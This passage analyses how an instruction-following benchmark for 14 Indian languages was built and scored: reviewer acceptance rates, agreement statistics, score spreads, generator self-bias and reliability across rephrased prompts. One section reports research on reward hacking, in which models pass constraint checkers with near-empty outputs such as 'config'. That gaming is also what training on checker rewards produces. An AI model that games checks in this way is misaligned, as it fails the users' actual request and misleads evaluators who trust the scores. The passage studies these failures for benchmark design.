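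A status field is the better choice for the sorting script's main decision, because it needs no more calls than the current marker and separates unsafe passages from contested ones. A phrase list is useful only as a backup for catching refusals that ignore the agreed format. The list should include phrases from each target language. The script should check only the opening words of each text against it and send any matches to a person. A developer with the resources for a second model could run it on the accepted passages to look for misses.

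## Human review and what the scores show

After the automatic steps, someone has to read the prompts. For IndicIFEval-Ground, Jayakumar and colleagues hired one native speaker with linguistic qualifications to review the prompts in each language. The reviewer's spreadsheet showed each prompt next to its constraint line and included three questions, none of them about safety.

| Question | Fault it can catch | Fault it can miss |
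|---|---|---|
| Is the text meaningful by itself? | a garbled or unclear sentence | a fluent request that nobody would make |
| Does the prompt state the constraint clearly? | a missing keyword or number | a checker that counts by a different rule |
| Does answering require a context paragraph? | a request to summarize a passage that isn't there | an included passage that gives a private person's address |

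Reviewers picked their answers from menus. The first question had two "yes" options, one of which was for prompts with small mistakes that the reviewer could still understand. Reviewers could accept or drop a prompt but not rewrite it, because Jayakumar and colleagues wanted to keep subjective editing out of the data. This rule is simple to apply, but it wastes some good material. If the generator wrote a natural request but left out the number, the team had to drop the whole prompt, although adding the number would have taken seconds.

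### Acceptance rates

Reviewers accepted 5,171 of the 6,137 grounded prompts, or 84%. They accepted 96.5% of the translated prompts, which the team had already repaired with scripts and by hand.

| Language | Grounded prompts accepted | Share | Share of 490 translated prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punjabi | 409 of 414 | 98.8% | 96.7% |
| Tamil | 430 of 442 | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Marathi | 384 of 415 | 92.5% | 98.6% |
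| Telugu | 375 of 430 | 87.2% | 99.6% |
| Kannada | 341 of 392 | 87.0% | 93.3% |
| Hindi | 457 of 527 | 86.7% | 99.4% |
| Gujarati | 377 of 446 | 84.5% | 98.4% |
| Urdu | 337 of 399 | 84.5% | 99.2% |
| Sanskrit | 336 of 406 | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Bengali | 409 of 502 | 81.5% | 92.7% |
| Nepali | 341 of 419 | 81.4% | 95.5% |
| Odia | 368 of 460 | 80.0% | 96.5% |
| Malayalam | 350 of 446 | 78.5% | 100% |
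| Assamese | 257 of 439 | 58.5% | 89.8% |

Assamese scores lowest in both halves. The models that wrote and translated the prompts may be weak in Assamese, or the Assamese reviewer may be strict. In Malayalam, the same person seems to have reviewed both halves, accepting every translated prompt but rejecting more than a fifth of the generated ones. If so, general strictness can't explain the difference, although the two halves also used different questions.

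### What a single reviewer can't show

An acceptance rate combines the quality of the prompts with the habits of the reviewer. Let q be the share of prompts that are sound, a the share of sound prompts that the reviewer accepts, and b the share of faulty prompts that the reviewer accepts by mistake. Then

acceptance rate = q × a + (1 − q) × b.

With one reviewer, only the acceptance rate is known. The table shows three made-up combinations that fit the real rates.

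| Case | Sound prompts (q) | Sound prompts accepted (a) | Faulty prompts accepted (b) | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assamese, balanced reviewer | 57% | 95% | 10% | 58% |
| Assamese, strict reviewer | 90% | 65% | 0% | 58% |
| Punjabi, lenient reviewer | 88% | 100% | 90% | 99% |

In the last two cases, the generator did slightly better in Assamese than in Punjabi, even though the acceptance rates are 40 points apart.

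Trained reviewers can disagree considerably. When Ingimundarson and colleagues labelled the Icelandic tests, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.22 to 0.74. Jayakumar and colleagues did not report a figure for agreement between reviewers, which they list as a limitation, and they plan to have more reviewers do spot checks.

Having a second reviewer check 100 prompts in each language would add 1,400 judgments, about 23% more work. In languages such as Punjabi, where almost every prompt passes, Cohen's kappa could be close to zero even if the two reviewers agreed on 98% of the prompts.

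Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *DynamicMCPBench*, a test of models that use software tools. They dealt with it by reporting Gwet's AC1, an agreement measure that stays stable when nearly all labels are the same. Their annotators judged 99% of the questions valid, with an AC1 of 0.99.

Agreement still doesn't show whether both reviewers are lenient. A developer can test for leniency by hiding 20 deliberately broken prompts in each spreadsheet, some with the wrong number and some with the constraint missing. The share of these broken prompts that a reviewer accepts is a direct estimate of b.

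Kamiński and colleagues also had people check the scoring, which a review of the prompts doesn't cover. Annotators reviewed all 750 of one model's results and agreed with the program's scores 74% of the time. They agreed with about 95% of the passes, so most of the errors were responses wrongly marked as failures. A similar check on a few hundred Indian-language responses would show whether the keyword checkers count keywords the way native speakers do.

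### The IndicIFEval scores

Jayakumar and colleagues report loose prompt-level accuracy. The table gives averages over the 14 languages for some of the 19 models with scores on both halves.

| Model | Translated half | Grounded half |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.0% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5 | 88.9% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.5% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.8% | 75.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.1% | 63.3% |
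| Qwen3 14B | 71.1% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.2% | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.9% | 61.4% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 24.4% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.3% | 52.7% |

Jayakumar and colleagues warn that the two halves aren't directly comparable because their prompts differ in complexity, topic and structure. A model's higher score on one half therefore doesn't mean it followed instructions better there. It is still fair to ask how well each half separates strong models from weak ones.

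The models' scores span 72 points on the translated half and 35 on the grounded half. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, is 63 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on translated prompts but only 1.2 points behind on grounded ones, where it is ahead in six of the 14 languages. In Gujarati, the even smaller Llama 3.2 1B passed 13.4% of the translated prompts, compared with 91.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. On the grounded Gujarati prompts, Llama 3.2 1B scored 65.0% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 61.0%.

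The scores on the grounded half contain some signal. Across the 19 models, the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of about 0.76, where 1 would mean the same order. But Gemini 3 Pro and a model with three billion parameters score nearly the same, and it is hard to believe that they follow instructions in Bengali or Tamil about equally well.

### Possible reasons for the narrow spread

Three explanations seem plausible, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm or rule out any of them because Jayakumar and colleagues don't break down the grounded scores by constraint type.

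Weak models can pass most forbidden-word prompts even if they ignore the constraint. If the six constraint types are equally common, these prompts make up a sixth of the total, and a model that would otherwise pass 26.9% of prompts would score about 39%. That increase is too small to explain Llama 3.2 3B's 61.4%, and it can't explain why the strongest models score so low.

The translated and grounded prompts have different mixes of constraints. Translated prompts can have up to three constraints, and a weak model loses far more than a strong one when it has to meet several at once. Some also require English capital letters in response to an Indian-language prompt. On that group of constraints, the Llama and Aya families scored more than 50 points lower than they did with English prompts. The grounded prompts have no such constraints, and the examples that Jayakumar and colleagues show have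 one constraint each. These differences should make the grounded prompts easier, mostly for weak models but also slightly for strong ones.

Something else must be lowering the strong models' scores, and ambiguous counts could be the cause. If the checker treats "2 times" as exactly two, a long, rich text is more likely than three plain sentences to exceed the count and fail. This explanation doesn't work if the checker treats the number as a minimum, because the long text then has the advantage.

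A small calculation shows that no simple mixture of easy and broken prompts is enough. Let f be the share of prompts that every response passes, g the share that every response fails, and s a model's score on the translated half. If the remaining prompts are as hard as the translated ones, the grounded score is

f + (1 − f − g) × s.

Fitting this to Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.2 3B implies that only about 2% of prompts can distinguish the models, while fitting it to GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 3B implies about 23%. The same test can't have both values, so some feature of the grounded prompts must affect Gemini and GPT-5 differently.

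The scores also cluster by developer. The five Google models with four billion parameters or more, from Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 3 Pro, all score between 60.2% and 63.3%, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini differ by 0.1 points. This could be because models from one developer share writing habits that fail a checker, such as long answers or added headings. Reading a few dozen of Gemini's failures would probably settle this.

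Faulty prompts that a lenient reviewer let through don't appear to be the main cause. If they were, languages with high acceptance rates should have lower scores, but the correlation between acceptance rate and score across the 14 languages is only 0.08. This is a weak test, though, because each language has different prompts.

A developer can measure free passes without running any model again by scoring each response against the constraint from another prompt, chosen at random from those in the same language. For example, an essay on farming will nearly always pass a ban on "building" but will rarely use "citizenship" exactly four times. The pass rate for these mismatched pairs, reported for each constraint type, estimates how much of the score any fluent text would earn.

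### Whether a generator favours its own family

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the grounded prompts, and later Google models took the test. A model might do better on prompts in a familiar style or on topics it handles well.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, tested seven models on questions the models had written themselves. To compare tests of different difficulty, they divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models. Self-bias is this ratio on the model's own test minus the ratio on a test written by people. For example, a model that scores 10% above the reference average on its own questions and matches that average on human-written ones has a self-bias of 0.10. The seven models' self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

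Most of this bias came from wrong answers in the answer key. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to make it again when taking the test, and gets credit for it. Yuan and colleagues attribute 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to these errors. The rest came from the choice of topics and the style of the questions.

A test with verifiable constraints has no such key. The values in IndicIFEval-Ground come from the seed text, and a program applies them. The topic and style biases added up to 0.045 in mathematics and 0.014 in language understanding. At the grounded half's average score of 60.3%, biases of that size would amount to about 2.7 and 0.8 points. This is only a rough guide, because the tasks differ and Yuan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini instead of human annotators for part of the analysis.

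The bias may be larger in languages with little training data. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for each other to translate, in languages such as Bemba and Aymara. When a separate program scored the translations, each model's rank among the three was 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the other two models' texts. When each model also judged the translations, this advantage grew to 0.26 to 0.55 places.

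Xu and colleagues found that each model's texts resembled one another even when their topics differed. They suggest that a model with a limited command of a language reuses a few patterns, which it can then translate more easily than competing models can. In Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of Gemini's texts were heavily repetitive. The effect is probably weaker in IndicIFEval, because a generator that writes from a real Assamese or Sanskrit passage has more material to use.

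*DynamicMCPBench*'s scoring is the closest match to IndicIFEval's. Models from several families wrote the tasks, and a program scored the results. Models scored an average of only 0.5 points higher on tasks from their own family, and the median difference was slightly negative. Some gaps were much larger. GLM-5.1 scored 71.9% on its own family's tasks and 46.4% on the others, and GPT-5.4 mini had a gap of 28 points. When Kamiński and colleagues removed each model's own-family tasks, GLM-5.1 fell from second place to third, and the rest of the ranking hardly changed.

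IndicIFEval's results show no sign of a large advantage for Google. Gemini 3 Pro is 1.1 points ahead of GPT-5 on the translated half and 13.3 points behind on the half that Gemini wrote. Whatever is lowering Google's scores could still be masking a small advantage.

A better test would have two model families write prompts from the same seed texts. Suppose Google's model beats OpenAI's by 2 points on prompts written by Gemini and loses by 2 points on those written by GPT-5. The 4-point difference between these results is the sum of the two families' advantages on their own prompts. It doesn't depend on which model is better overall, because that affects both comparisons equally.

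### Responses that pass without answering

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured how IFBench's constraints affect the quality of strong models' answers. They gave the models each request with and without its constraint, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the responses from 1 to 10.

In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro received a request for an explanation, with and without a constraint requiring exactly five numbers. Without the constraint, its response received an average rating of 9.33. With the constraint, its entire response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed the checker but received a rating of 2.00.

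The example is an extreme case of a general pattern. All the models wrote good responses to the requests alone, but adding the constraint lowered quality, and the drop tended to be largest for the models with the highest constraint scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes widely used comparisons of models, measures instruction following only by the constraint scores on IFBench, so its figures don't reflect this drop.

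Some loss of quality is unavoidable, since many IFBench constraints make a good answer harder to write. The ratings may also exaggerate the loss. The judges apparently compared each response with the request but not the constraints, so obeying a constraint could look like a mistake.

Model judges are also biased. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to models from their own families, by amounts that can change a close ranking. Averaging three judges from different companies reduces this problem, and no plausible bias would lead a judge to accept "No. 0 1 2 3 4," as an explanation.

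#### Training on the checker's verdict

The problem gets worse when developers use checkers to train models, as Pyatkin and colleagues had already found. Yoon and colleagues trained five configurations of small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. The reward was the share of constraints a response met. They then repeated the training with their own method, CALIF.

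| Version | Constraint score on IFBench | Quality, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| Trained on checker rewards | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| Trained with CALIF | 34.64% | 4.59 |

Training with rewards from the checkers raised the constraint score by 18 points but lowered rated quality by a third. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only rater of these responses, but bias toward its own model family can't explain the drop, because it was comparing versions of the same Qwen and Tülu models.

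Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points where a response had failed before training and passed afterwards, and by 1.26 even where both responses passed. One request was to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. The original model wrote a sound, short explanation. After training, its entire response was "config". Both responses passed the test, but the quality rating fell from 7 to 1.

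CALIF adds a measure of whether a response looks like an answer to the request. The original model calculates how probable the response would be if the prompt had contained no constraint. If the request is to explain a function, the response "Config" gets a very low probability. Yoon and colleagues compute this probability for two reference responses from the original model, one written with the constraint and one without. A new response whose probability falls between the two gets a small bonus if it also meets at least one constraint. A response whose probability is above both gets no reward at all, because repetitive text is also highly probable. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded probability directly, one model's responses more than tripled in length and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

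Constraints on words produced both the largest gains in constraint scores and the largest losses in quality. Four of IndicIFEval-Ground's six constraint types concern a particular word, so its scores could hide a similar loss of quality. A checker will pass a text in broken Bengali as long as the keyword appears the right number of times. This might partly explain why very small models do so well on the grounded half. Having a native speaker rate 50 passing responses from each of a few models would show whether those responses are also well written.

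### Passing every version of a prompt

Yoon and colleagues look at what a pass leaves out. Another question is whether the model would pass again if the user had phrased the prompt differently. Dong and colleagues measure this with reliable@k, the general form of the ten-prompt rule that they applied to IFEval. They call the related versions of a prompt "cousin prompts". For an item with k of these,

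reliable@k = 1 if the model passes all k prompts, and 0 otherwise.

The score for the test is the average over all items. With k = 1, it is ordinary accuracy.

Pass^k looks similar to reliable@k, but it requires a model to succeed k times on the same prompt. Kamiński and colleagues use pass^3, and the strongest models scored 7 to 8 points lower on it than on single attempts. Pass^k shows how much luck affects a model's answers, while reliable@k shows how much the wording and details of the prompt affect them. Dong and colleagues largely removed luck by having each model choose the most probable token at every step.

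They tested 46 models. The last column below gives the fall as a share of the original score.

| Model | reliable@1 | reliable@10 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3% | 61.6% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 61.8% |

Dong and colleagues emphasise that the ranking changes. Among the open models, Gemma 3 27B is 17th on ordinary accuracy and 7th on reliable@10. The jump is less impressive than it sounds, because only 1.8 points, or about ten of the 541 items, separate second place from seventh. The large gap between Llama 3.3 70B and the rest is firmer evidence. Llama 3.1 70B, the previous version of the same size, reached only 57.1%, so something other than size must explain the improvement.

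Developers can also train for reliable@k. When Dong and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 7B model on other variants of IFEval prompts, its reliable@10 score rose above 45%, while training on a general set of instructions lowered it slightly. They had removed exact copies of the test prompts from the training data, but the variants came from the same original prompts, so part of the gain may reflect familiarity with those prompts.

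Reliable@3 would be practical for a test like IndicIFEval-Ground. The generator could write three prompts from each seed text, with the same keyword and count but different tasks. A model that used the word four times in each of a report, an email and a speech would show more control than one that did so in a single text. Reviewers would have three times as many prompts to read, so the test might need fewer seed texts.

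### What a release should document

Most of the open questions about IndicIFEval-Ground are about information its developers could have recorded while building it. A release of generated prompts should include at least the following.

| Record | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| the generator's name and version, the date and the full template | repeat the process and look for favouritism |
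| counts of seed texts, provider blocks, refusal markers, malformed outputs and dropped prompts, by language and constraint type | see what each filter removed |
| the checker's code and a plain statement of how it counts | compare the rule with the wording of the prompts |
| the review questions, the number of reviewers, their agreement and their results on planted faults | separate good prompts from lenient reviewing |
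| scores by constraint type, with the pass rate for mismatched responses | subtract the passes that any text would earn |
| the models' responses, with the length limit and scoring rule | count refusals and judge the quality of the answers |

Jayakumar and colleagues publish their templates, scoring scripts and acceptance counts by language. Scores by constraint type would be the easiest missing record to add, because the existing results already contain them. They would also show whether the small Llama models score high because of the forbidden-word constraints.
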